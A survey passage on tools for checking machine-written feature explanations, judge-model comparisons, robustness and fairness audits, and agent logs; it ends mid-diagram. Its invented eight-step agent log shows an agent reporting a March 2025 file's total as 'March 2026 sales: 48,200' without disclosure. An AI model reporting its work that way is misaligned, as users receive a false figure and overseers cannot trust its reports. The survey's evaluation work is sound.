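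## Checking machine-written explanations of model parts

Language models write most descriptions of features, because there are too many features for people to describe. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that describing a million sparse autoencoder features with an open model costs $200. A second language model usually scores the descriptions. Since nobody knows the correct description of any feature, a mistake that both models make can go unnoticed.

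*DECODE* presents a visual analytics system that brings people back into checking machine-written explanations of model parts. It relies partly on three automatic scores, each with its own weaknesses.

### The scores and what they miss

In the original 2023 method, called simulation, a model reads a description and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute and measure how well the description helps a reader separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. DECODE uses three of these tests. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

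For the detection score, a scorer model reads the description and a mixture of texts, then predicts which texts activate the feature. It doesn't have to identify which token activates the feature, so "legal contracts" could score well as a description of a feature that responds only to the word "hereby".

The fuzz score tests single tokens. A program marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A description can pass this test even if it gets the context wrong. Suppose a feature responds to "the", but only in recipes. The description "the word 'the'" would do well on the fuzz test and badly on the detection test, because almost every text contains "the".

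The embedding score needs no scorer model. It is the probability that the embedding of a random activating text is closer to the description's embedding than that of a random non-activating text. The score is a poor test of descriptions of spelling patterns, such as "words ending in 'm'", because embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions on 700 texts. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzz, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding. They recommend using more than one score. *FADE* (2025) proposes four other measures and also warns that methods based on a single measure often give incomplete or misleading descriptions.

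Using several scores doesn't help with weaknesses they share. One such weakness is that random non-activating texts are too easy to reject, which also affected Goodfire's test of neuron descriptions. In *SAGE* (2025), Han, Xu and colleagues discuss a feature that the Neuronpedia site described as English negative contractions with "n't", although it responded to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't". Tested on random texts, this description would score too well, because many of them contain no negative contraction at all.

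Explainers are also often shown only the texts that activate a model part most strongly, which makes their descriptions too narrow. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, and attributes the low recall to this problem.

Some features, like the "capital" feature in the Dallas example, are also easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found one that leads to words about reputation but has no simple pattern in its inputs. Its detection score was 0.6.

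Finally, a high score may only mean that a feature is simple. This may be why autoencoder features from transformers with random weights can score about as well as features from trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

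### DECODE's three stages

A low score may mean that the explainer overlooked a pattern or that there was no pattern to find. Better prompts could fix the first problem, but the second may require retraining the autoencoder. DECODE separates such cases with one question at each stage.

| Stage and question | Category | Meaning | Source of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do similar features divide a concept sensibly? | Incoherent Splitting | Two features share one concept with an arbitrary boundary | Autoencoder |
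| 2. Do the explanations fit the examples? | Well-Explained | They capture the shared pattern | None |
| 3. What went wrong? | Missed Syntax | They omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | Explainer |
| | Missed Context | They omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer |
| | Noisy Activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Autoencoder |

The developers applied the system to 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature has 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of its range of activation strengths. It also has three explanations, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each explanation has a fuzz score, a detection score and an embedding score.

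### Agreement in place of truth

Without correct answers, DECODE borrows a method from qualitative research, in which several people interpret the same material independently and treat agreement as a sign of reliability. A program splits each explanation into phrases and puts phrases with similar meanings into clusters. If an explainer wrote p phrases, each has a weight of 1/p, so longer explanations don't count for more. For N explainers, the score of cluster k is

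Sₖ = (eₖ − 1)/(N − 1) × Wₖ,

where eₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in the cluster and Wₖ is the total weight of its phrases. The consensus score for the feature is the sum of the cluster scores divided by N.

Suppose three explainers write two phrases each, so every phrase has a weight of 0.5. All three mention legal documents, two mention missing items and one mentions footnotes. The cluster scores are 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0 × 0.5 = 0, and the consensus is (1.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.67.

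The consensus would still be 0.67 if the feature had nothing to do with legal documents. Language models could agree on a wrong explanation because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

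In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for majority verdicts overall, but unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. At the same correlation, DECODE's three explainers would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) likewise concludes that agreement indicates correctness only under some conditions.

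These studies used questions with fixed answers, so their exact figures may not apply to written explanations. DECODE's developers accept that explainers may share biases and use the three scores as a second check. However, Llama is both the scorer and one of the explainers. The three explainers also received different inputs, so some disagreements may come from those differences rather than from how hard a feature is to interpret.

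### Extending a few labels to 16,384 features

Nobody could inspect every feature by hand, so DECODE first applies simple filters. In stage 1, the user inspects only pairs of features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.40 by default). In stage 2, features with an average score below 0.35 go straight to stage 3.

The user labels some of the remaining cases, and a support vector machine, a classifier that works well with few examples, learns to predict the rest. Its only inputs are eight numbers for each pair in stage 1 and eleven for each feature later on, including summaries of the scores, consensus and activations, but not the texts or explanations themselves. It therefore works only if features with similar numbers have the same problem.

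The system also suggests what to label next. It starts with typical cases, one from each of 20 clusters (30 in stage 3), then moves to cases near the classifier's decision boundary, where one more label is most useful. Finally, it suggests cases where the classifier's prediction has high confidence but differs from those of two other classifiers. A chart tracks how many predictions change after each new label. Once few change, the user can apply the predictions to the remaining features.

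### The study with three experts

Three interpretability researchers, P1 to P3, each completed all three stages. They took 127, 112 and 132 minutes and assigned 138, 167 and 168 labels by hand. The table gives the final number of features in each category, with the number labeled by hand in parentheses.

| Category | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent Splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
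| Well-Explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Missed Syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed Context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Noisy Activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |

All three found that about half the features were well explained and that noisy activation was by far the most common failure. This suggests that retraining the autoencoder would help more than rewriting explanations. But a feature like the one for reputation could look noisy to someone who sees only its inputs, and the developers acknowledge that such features may need their own category. The counts for the two explainer failures are much less reliable, since P1's 731 cases of missed context, for example, are based on two labels.

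The developers measured accuracy by comparing the labels with a reference set and computing macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. Rare categories therefore count as much as common ones.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores and thresholds alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, all labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, labels assigned by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, labels from the classifier | 0.23 to 0.29 |
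| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

A single expert with a classifier did barely better than the scores alone, but they made different errors. The scores-only method found 10 percent of the noisy features and labeled 58 percent of them well explained, while the experts found 67 to 87 percent. It was a weak baseline for noisy features because it accepted explanations with an average score as low as 0.35, which is worse than guessing. A stricter cutoff might have caught more of them. For incoherent splitting, the scores-only method found 77 percent of cases, compared with 23 to 44 percent for the experts.

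### How far to trust the reference labels

The reference set contains the 233 features that at least one expert had assigned a final category by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the developers labeled them independently, without seeing the experts' labels. Claude also wrote a reason for each of its labels, and the developer consulted these reasons before deciding the final labels.

The F1 scores therefore measure agreement with one of the system's developers, who had read a language model's arguments. An expert who disagreed with the developer may have been wrong or may have applied a different standard. The experts also disagreed among themselves, mainly about how strict to be in separating well-explained from noisy features. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.48 and 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

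How the developers chose the 233 features also affects the combined experts' score. At least one expert had labeled each feature by hand, so the score of 0.62 includes no classifier labels. It is close to what each expert achieved alone on hand-labeled features. Replacing classifier labels with another expert's hand-assigned labels added a net 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting added only 9.

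Classifiers assigned all the labels for the other 16,151 features, and the study has no reference labels to check them. The classifiers may be more accurate on these features than on the reference set, which contains many cases the system selected for their difficulty. The evidence is still only enough to estimate roughly what usually goes wrong, but not to diagnose a particular feature.

### Reading two features side by side

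P1's inspection of features 13143 and 13256 shows why stage 1 examines pairs. Feature 13143 responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 responded only to "state". Each feature's explanation was accurate and would have passed a check on its own, but comparing their examples suggested that feature 13143 covered every "sta" word except "state". P1 labeled the pair as incoherent splitting because no concept explains that exception. Anyone who used feature 13143 to detect the prefix would miss "state", one of the most common words that begin with it.

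### Reading the machine's answer first

The experts used the consensus clusters more than the scores. P1 ignored the scores, P3 said they had little influence, and P2 checked them but never changed a judgment because of them.

P2 usually read the clusters before the examples. For feature 10361, P2 saw the cluster "missing", looked for that pattern, found few matches and decided the explanation needed revision. On a closer look in stage 3, P2 noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to "well explained". The same thing happened with two other features. The developers call this anchoring, in which early information influences later judgments too much. P1 and P3 read the examples first and did not show the effect.

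The anchoring's effect on P2's accuracy is less clear. The word "missing" may have made P2 search too literally at first, in which case the final label was better. Or P2 may have stretched the examples to fit the machine's description. A test with one person and three features is too small to show which happened.

The developers sensibly recommend that users see the evidence before the consensus, but in stage 1 their interface displays the highest-scoring explanation above each feature's examples. Hiding explanations until the user has written down a guess would be a simple change, and comparing the two versions would properly test the effect of seeing an explanation first.

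### Agents that run their own tests

P3 also wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature responded, which the ConceptViz tool from Li and colleagues already allows. Other researchers have built agents that run this test automatically, and their work is the main argument for more automation.

In Han and colleagues' system, SAGE, GPT-5 proposes four explanations from the examples that activate a feature most strongly. It then writes a test text for each explanation, measures the feature's activation on that text, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. The measured activations provide evidence that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

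In one test, a model wrote new sentences from each explanation. A sentence counted as a success if it reached at least half the highest activation in the original examples. Across three models, the average success rate was 59 percent with SAGE's explanations and 30 percent with Neuronpedia's. The gap was smaller when a model used the explanations to predict activations on unseen text, where the average correlation was 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. SAGE's larger gain therefore came on the test that closely resembles what its agents do while refining their explanations. The sample was also small, with ten features from each of four layers per model.

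Activation tests can expose descriptions that merely sound right. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains an explainer on activation feedback, reports that the baseline explained one feature as third-person singular verbs. Texts written from that description failed to activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a similar system that also reports when several different explanations fit a feature equally well. The system refines an initial explanation up to four times and ranks all the versions on seven measures. A refined version ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

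These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. If all five versions were equally good and their rankings varied at random, one of the four refined versions would come first 80 percent of the time. The system also uses the same seven measures to guide the revisions and pick the winner, and several of these measures rely on a language model's judgment. Comparing the first and last versions on new texts would be more convincing.

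Giving an agent more autonomy doesn't always improve its explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains what the parts of a known circuit do. On six tasks from published research, it did about as well as a model that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. Claude Opus 4.1, the model underlying the agent, had memorized at least one of the published circuits, including the numbers of its attention heads. When the researchers scrambled most of the experimental results for that circuit, performance fell sharply, so memory alone could not explain the agent's answers.

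Haklay and colleagues also found problems in the human explanations used as the standard. One attention head had been labeled in published work as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time.

One proposed test needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Groups of heads from the published papers did much better on this test than random groups, and the agent's groups fell in between on average. The test can support the claim that heads belong together, but it can't show that the description of their shared job is right.

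Agents can test an explanation on new text, so they have better evidence for improving it. DECODE's experts judged only explanations written without such testing, and an agent might catch some of the patterns those explanations missed. Noisy features would remain, because they have no pattern to describe. Incoherent splitting could become harder to notice. For example, an agent that tested feature 13143 on the word "state" might describe it as "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'". That explanation would be accurate and would probably score well, even though the autoencoder would still have the flaw.

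## Comparing outputs for quality, robustness and fairness

Developers can compare two models without looking at features or neurons. They run both on the same prompts and count how often each gives the better answer. The resulting score can hide a serious failure. Suppose model A competes with model B on 1,000 prompts, with no ties:

| Prompts | Number | Wins for A | Win rate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
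| General | 900 | 522 | 58% |
| Medical | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |

A looks like the better model overall, but it loses 72 of the 100 medical comparisons. These make up only a tenth of the test, so they lower its overall win rate by just three points. That rate depends on the mix of prompts: with the same two models, it would have been 43 percent if half the prompts had been medical.

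The medical prompts are a slice, a subset of test inputs that share a property and are examined separately from the overall average. Win rates on small slices can also mislead. If two models are equally good, a given model will almost never win as few as 28 of 100 comparisons by chance, but it will win three or fewer of ten about 17 percent of the time. In a test with forty slices of ten prompts each, about seven would have a win rate that low by chance, so a chart of win rates should also show the number of prompts in each slice.

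Tools for examining scores in this way predate today's chatbots. Neo extends the confusion matrix to hierarchical labels and to inputs with several labels. SliceTeller finds slices on which a model does badly and estimates how improving one would affect the others, so a developer can see the trade-off before retraining. Analysts often define slices by known properties such as topic, but AttributionScanner, in the IEEE VIS 2025 program, looks for slices without such metadata.

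### Verdicts from a judge model

Neo and SliceTeller rely on correct answers for comparison, which don't exist for tasks like essay writing. Developers therefore often ask another language model, the judge, to read two answers and pick the better one. Google's LLM Comparator is a tool for examining these verdicts. Developers had been loading the verdicts into spreadsheets, which are awkward for long texts, and switching to other programs for further analysis (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, *LLM Comparator*, 2024).

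The judge gives each pair of answers a rating and a short reason. Evaluation software turns each rating into a number, such as 1.5 for "A is much better", 1.0 for "A is better" and −1.5 for "B is much better". The judge often rates a pair several times, and the software averages the numbers. A wins if the average is above 0.3, B wins if it is below −0.3, and anything in between is a tie.

If four of six ratings say "A is better" and two say "B is better", the average is 0.33 and A wins. If one of the two had said "B is much better", the average would have been 0.25, which counts as a tie. The win rate treats the 0.33 win the same as one in which all six ratings say "A is much better", so the tool also shows a histogram of the scores.

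Another chart shows win rates by prompt category. In the example above, the medical bar would stand out. The developer could click on it to filter the table of prompts and answers, then read the comparisons A lost. The table colors the words that the two answers share, which makes the differences easier to find.

A language model summarizes the judge's reasons by reading a sample of them and writing labels for common themes, such as "is more concise". The tool matches the other reasons to these labels by comparing embeddings, then counts how often each theme favored A or B. The developer can also generate new labels for the medical prompts alone. If "gives clear warnings" favored B 40 times and A twice, the developer would have a promising hypothesis about why A loses.

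It would still need testing, because a judge's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict. The summaries also leave out dissenting ratings. In the four-to-two case, the table would summarize only the four ratings in favor of A, so the developer would have to open the detailed results to see the other two.

Some checks need no language model. The tool lists phrases that are much more common in one model's answers than in the other's. In one comparison, "Here's an example" appeared 150 times for one model and three times for the other. Users can also write a small function that counts words or detects bulleted lists.

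In its first three months, more than 400 people used the tool to analyze over 1,000 comparisons. Kahng and colleagues then watched six Google employees examine their own recent evaluations. One hid the judge's scores and tried to predict them, which is a good way to check whether a judge can be trusted. Another noticed that one category had a high win rate and that many of the reasons were about conciseness, then used a word count to find answers that were too short. The study shows how people use the tool, but it did not compare the tool with a spreadsheet or check the participants' conclusions.

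### Biases of the judge

Judge models have systematic biases. According to Palani and Setlur, whose Lexara toolkit uses such models, a judge can favor an answer because of its position, because it is long or contains concrete details, or because the judge itself generated it.

Repeating a judgment averages out random variation but not bias. Suppose a judge that sees two equally good answers picks the first one 60 percent of the time. If answer A always comes first, it will win about 60 percent of the comparisons, however often the judge repeats them. Showing every pair in both orders brings A's expected win rate to 50 percent.

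Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. A developer could use LLM Comparator's word counts to see whether model A still wins when the two answers are about equally long. If it doesn't, people should rate a sample of the answers. Adding more model judges has limited benefit, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

As safeguards, Lexara recommends a judge from a different model family, varies the order of the items, and scores each answer against a reference instead of another answer. It also cuts answers to similar lengths, although this could remove a mistake or a crucial caveat. It shows the judge's reasons and lets a person override the score.

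### Partial credit for charts

Lexara evaluates charts as well as text, and charts often can't be graded simply as right or wrong. One analyst asked for "profit over time" when the data contained only net revenue and cost, and the system plotted net revenue. Some users would accept this as a reasonable guess, and others would call it an error.

The toolkit therefore gives partial credit. A chart with the right rows and fields but a minor error in how it combines the values, such as a count in place of a sum, scores 70 out of 100 for data fidelity. For chart type, Lexara checks which charts Tableau's recommendation engine suggests for the same fields. The top suggestion scores 100, any other suggestion scores 50, and all other chart types score 0.

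Some of this credit seems too generous. Plotting shipping dates instead of order dates scores 87 for field similarity, and plotting product category instead of region scores 39, but either chart could answer the wrong question. A developer who sorts results by score should still look at the charts near the top. Lexara makes this easy by displaying each chart with its specification.

A judge model produces four of Lexara's five measures for text, using instructions that include examples rated by data analysts. Palani and Setlur found in a two-week diary study that Lexara helped six developers choose models and prompts. All six were among the 22 developers whose interviews had shaped the toolkit, so its criteria were likely to suit them.

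### Differences in coding habits

Many models now pass the same coding tests, but they may still write very different programs. In *Token Signatures of Code*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present CLIC, a tool for comparing how models write code. They had each of 10 models write 1,000 programs for each of 22 machine-learning tasks, then repeated the process once, producing 440,000 programs.

For each pair of models, CLIC counts how often the 500 most common words and symbols occur in each program. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these counts, to predict which model wrote a program. An accuracy near 50 percent means the tree can't distinguish the models. The second set of programs serves as a control. If a model's coding style is stable, the tree should fail to separate its two sets.

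The tool then removes the most informative word and retrains the tree. If removing "print" lowers accuracy from 95 to 50 percent, the models differ only in their use of that word, which a line in the prompt might change. If accuracy stays high because the tree can use other words instead, the models differ in more than that one word. The interface plots the effect of each removal and lets the user return to an earlier step.

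CLIC measures difference rather than quality, so a developer has to read the code to find out whether frequent "print" statements are clutter or useful progress messages.

### Small changes to a prompt

To test robustness, an analyst runs many altered versions of a prompt, groups the responses and looks for small changes to the prompt that greatly change the response. Such an effect is a fault if the change should be irrelevant to the answer. For example, a typing error should not alter a medical recommendation, although a different stage of pregnancy sometimes should.

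LLM Analyzer, the counterfactual system by Cheng and colleagues, changes whole phrases because deleting single words often makes a sentence ungrammatical. Deleting "in" from "pain in the neck", for example, leaves "pain the neck". The system uses the sentence's grammar to find phrases it can remove as a unit. In a test on 5,000 sentences from five fields, it made about 46 versions of each, and an automatic checker found no new grammatical errors in 97.2 percent of the versions. But correct grammar is not enough, because a medical question without any symptoms can be grammatical and still impossible to answer.

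The user first defines an outcome, such as "the answer contains 'nitrofurantoin'". The system runs each version five times and records how often the outcome occurs. It then scores each phrase's average effect using the SHAP method and colors the phrases by score.

These scores can hide how phrases work together. In the following invented example, each cell gives the probability of the outcome:

| Phrases in the prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 |
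|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the first | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Only the second | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each phrase has a SHAP score of 0.4 in both cases. But in case 1 each phrase adds 0.4 whether or not the other is present, while in case 2 either phrase adds only 0.2 without the other. LLM Analyzer would show this difference immediately, because it lets the user select phrases and group the versions by which of those phrases they contain.

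Cheng and colleagues demonstrate the system with a question about a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has symptoms of a urinary tract infection. GPT-3.5 correctly recommended the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. In the demonstration, a fictional trainee doctor merges some of the 26 phrases until 14 remain. This reduces the possible combinations of present and absent phrases from 67 million to 16,384, and the grammar rules exclude some of those.

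She then selects the versions that mention both the symptoms and the stage of pregnancy. Most of them lead to the right answer, but for 20 the model recommends nitrofurantoin less than half the time. Next, she changes "22 weeks" to "38 weeks", when doctors should no longer prescribe the drug. The model recommends it less often but doesn't stop altogether. With a single test at 38 weeks, she might have seen the right answer and missed the danger.

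In the user study, eight people with experience of language models had 20 minutes to work out why GPT-3.5 gave a particular answer, what would change it and what would leave it the same. All eight completed the task. On a five-point scale, they gave the system an average of 4.12 for ease of use and 3.88 for ease of learning, and most of them praised the grouping function. The study didn't compare the system with another tool, and the ratings don't show whether participants could have predicted the model's answer to a new version of the prompt.

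Predicting what a model will do when its prompt changes is a demanding test of an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave AI agents the results of common interpretability techniques and asked them to make such predictions. None of the techniques improved the predictions, across two target models and three families of predictor models. The study did not test people using a visual interface, but its result is a good reason to run the altered prompt whenever possible.

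### Damaged images

A natural robustness test for models that take images is to damage the images in the ways that cameras and weather do. *VisMoDAl* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for examining how such damage affects the captions that the BLIP-2 model writes for photographs. It covers 16 types of damage, including motion blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity.

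In VisMoDAl, the user starts with line charts showing how six standard caption scores change as the damage becomes more severe. These scores measure how well a caption matches captions written by people, but the user can't tell from a drop what went wrong. VisMoDAl therefore breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations, with separate results for color, number and size.

Human captions also leave things out, so a correct detail can look like an error. Suppose the model mentions a street, a car and a dog, while the human caption mentions a street and a building. The car and the dog both look like errors. The system then uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to check whether "a photo of a car" fits the picture. If it does, the car no longer counts as an error.

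The paper's formula for the error rate divides the number of remaining errors by the sum of those errors and the matches with the human caption. The car is in neither group, so the error rate is one out of two, or 50 percent, although only one of the model's three objects was wrong.

A low error rate can also be misleading because a captioning model that stops mentioning colors makes no color errors. VisMoDAl therefore measures sensitivity, the share of a caption's content that concerns a given property. In a case study on images with altered contrast, sensitivity to color fell, which the error rate alone would not have shown.

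To find groups of failures, the system computes a distance between every two examples, with 0 meaning identical. Similarity between the images and between the captions determines 90 percent of the distance, and similarity between the errors determines the other 10 percent. Two unrelated photographs with a distance of 0.6 would still be 0.54 apart overall if they shared the same error. Two similar photographs with a distance of 0.1 would be only 0.19 apart overall, even if their errors were unrelated and had a distance of 1. The clusters are therefore good for finding the kinds of scene that cause failures, but examples of a single type of error could be scattered across the map.

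Users can select a cluster and add damaged versions of its images to the training data, instead of doing this for the whole dataset. Two experts, one of them a co-author, carried out the case studies, and Wang and colleagues also measured the improvement in robustness. The evaluation covers one task on one dataset, so it provides little evidence of how the method would work for newer models that hold conversations about images.

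### Fairness audits

Working visual tools for fairness audits are still rare. In their 2023 survey, Yang and colleagues mainly call for research on the subject, and some of the newer audit software is not built around an interactive display. *LangFair* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), for example, is a Python package that generates answers to a user's prompts and calculates measures of bias.

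An auditor can compare a model's answers to prompts that differ only in a group attribute, its error rates for different groups, or the people it depicts when a prompt doesn't specify a group. Error rates are the most familiar of these. Suppose a comment-screening model flags 12 percent of harmless comments that mention one group and 6 percent of those that mention another. With 100 comments per group, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 14 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance, which a bar chart without intervals wouldn't show.

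Collecting more answers costs money, especially when the auditor pays for each query. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) present a method that chooses the queries most likely to narrow the interval. Their results on two standard datasets suggest that it can make independent audits cheaper. The method is statistical, not visual, but a good chart of error rates would need to show the intervals it produces.

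#### Swapping names in a prompt

TreeTracer compares a model's continuations of prompts that differ only in a name or another group term. One test in *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) used the prompt "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". The tool inserted 15 female and 15 male names and collected 15 continuations for each name. It then merged each group's 225 continuations into a tree of flowing bands, colored by the type of word.

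A word can be missing from these samples even though the model gives it a reasonable probability. The tool therefore inserts each word after the prompts for both groups and asks the model for its probability. If the average is P_A for one group and P_B for the other, the first group's share is

P_A / (P_A + P_B).

With averages of 0.70 and 0.10, the share is 87.5 percent. An even split would be 50 percent. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model gave these results:

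| Next word | Share for female names | Share for male names |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| doctor | 40.7% | 59.3% |
| teacher | 60.2% | 39.8% |
| professional | 31.4% | 68.6% |

The word "professional" often led to phrases such as "professional soccer player". In a test with the much older GPT-2 XL, the word "religious" had an 80.5 percent share for Arab nationalities compared with Western ones.

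These results do measure a gap, but the shares do not show its size. Probabilities of 0.007 and 0.001 also give 87.5 percent, although the model would rarely write the word for either group. The results also lack a baseline. Comparing two random sets of male names would show how far the shares drift from 50 percent when gender does not differ.

The tree has a similar problem. To set the height of a word's box, it adds up the word's probabilities in all the sentences that contain it at that point, then divides by the number of those sentences that the display keeps. If 50 sentences contain "research" with a probability of 0.4 each and the display keeps five, the height is 20/5, or 4, which is too high to be a probability. A group whose sentences vary more in structure could get taller boxes even if no word is more likely.

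Seven computer science students used an older tool, which could not combine as many outputs, and then tried TreeTracer. They gave TreeTracer a usability score of 76.9, compared with an industry average of 68. Pelossi and colleagues did not test whether the students could tell real bias from random variation. The researchers note that small changes in punctuation or wording elsewhere in the prompt can alter the results, so an auditor should repeat the test with several sentences. *Position is Power* (2025) adds that audits should consider system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, because these also affect bias.

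Auditors also have to judge whether a difference between outputs is unfair, because even a large one can be appropriate. When Pelossi and colleagues replaced honey and vinegar with ammonia and cyanide in a question about home remedies, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model rightly switched from cautious advice to firm refusals.

#### Images from a neutral prompt

Vipera (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for auditing models that generate images. In one example, a fictional auditor requests 15 images with the prompt "A cinematic photo of a doctor". The tool draws a tree of what the images contain, such as a doctor in the foreground and an office in the background. The auditor adds "gender" under "doctor", a language model labels every image, and a bar chart shows that all 15 doctors are men. The tool then suggests replacing "doctor" with "nurse" and draws the new results in a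 different color for comparison.

If men and women were equally likely, 15 men in a row would occur about once in 33,000 attempts. But the auditor still has to decide what the right proportion is. It could be an equal split or the actual share of women among doctors, which varies by country.

Huang and colleagues tested the tool with 20 students and four expert auditors, who examined Stable Diffusion XL for 15 minutes with each of three versions. Everyone started with a basic version and finished with the full one. In between, half had the tree without the suggestions, and the other half the suggestions without the tree.

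Participants rated their own performance higher with the full version than with the basic one (p = 0.04 after correction for multiple comparisons). The reported p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The evidence that the suggestions reduced mental effort is stronger (p = 0.002) and would remain significant with a two-sided test. The fixed order is also a problem because participants knew the image model better by the time they used the full version.

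With the full version, participants tried more prompts and criteria but saved fewer charts and images as evidence (0.8 per prompt, compared with 1.2 in the basic version). They may have spent more time exploring, or may have already recorded the obvious problems. The AI wrote 78 percent of the criteria in the full version, so its suggestions also strongly influenced what people looked for.

The study did not measure how accurately participants estimated gaps between groups, and some of its findings give reason to be cautious about such estimates. Many participants noticed that the AI had labeled images wrongly, but only about half of them tried to correct the labels, and many ended up trusting the wrong results. If the labeling model misidentifies women more often than men, for example, the bar chart will show a false gender gap or hide a real one.

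## Reasoning traces and agent runs

A side-by-side comparison can show which of two answers is better, but it often doesn't show where the worse one went wrong. Many current models write a reasoning trace, a long intermediate text, before they answer. Agents are language models that call tools such as a web browser or a command line, read the results and continue, sometimes for hours. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run, including its messages, tool calls and results.

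Reasoning traces and records of agent runs are mostly plain text, so in principle anybody could read them, but their length makes this difficult. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which a small reasoning model wrote more than 15,000 tokens per mathematics question on average. Agent runs can be far longer. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) measured 3,973 runs by software agents, which averaged 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters each, roughly as much text as six novels.

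### From a log to a diagram

Most tools start by splitting the record into pieces. Agent logs already have some structure. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, logging software supplies details such as the model's name and which operation started which, but the messages themselves are free text. A reasoning trace has no such structure, so a tool may split it at line breaks or at words such as "wait".

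The next step is to label each piece, for example as a plan, an edit or a check. Fixed rules, a language model or a person can assign the labels. Hand labeling is slow. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which two researchers labeled 14,000 pairs of elements from 120 trajectories, and the initial work took months.

The tool then arranges the labeled pieces. A timeline keeps their order, a tree shows which pieces belong to which larger part, and a graph can merge repeated actions to reveal loops. AgentLens, an earlier system for histories of simulated agents, arranges events into a hierarchy of behaviors and sub-behaviors. Finally, the tool links every box or bar to the original text so users can check it.

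Wang and colleagues warn that a detailed log may not contain enough evidence. For instance, it might list every command but not whether the agent had permission to run it. Entries in the same format can also mean different things. Two systems may both record a "search" when one searched the web and the other searched a folder.

### An eight-step example

Suppose an agent has to report a shop's sales total for March 2026. Its log might look like this, with the contents of the files left out:

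| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | See what is there | List folders | sales, archive |
| 2 | The figures should be in "sales" | Open sales/march.csv | Error: file not found |
| 3 | Try again | Open sales/march.csv | Error: file not found |
| 4 | Look elsewhere | Search for "march" | archive/march_2025.csv |
| 5 | This must be the March file | Open archive/march_2025.csv | 412 rows |
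| 6 | Add up the sales | Add up sales | 48,200 |
| 7 | Check the first location again | Open sales/march.csv | Error: file not found |
| 8 | Report the total | Write answer | "March 2026 sales: 48,200" |

A graph that merges identical actions has six boxes instead of eight rows:

```
(1) List folders
     |
     v
(2, 3, 7) Open sales/march.csv: FAILED ----> (8) Write answer
     |                              ^
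     v                              |
(4) Search for "march"              |
     |                              |
     v                              |
(5) Open archive/march_2025.csv     |
     |                              |
     v                              |
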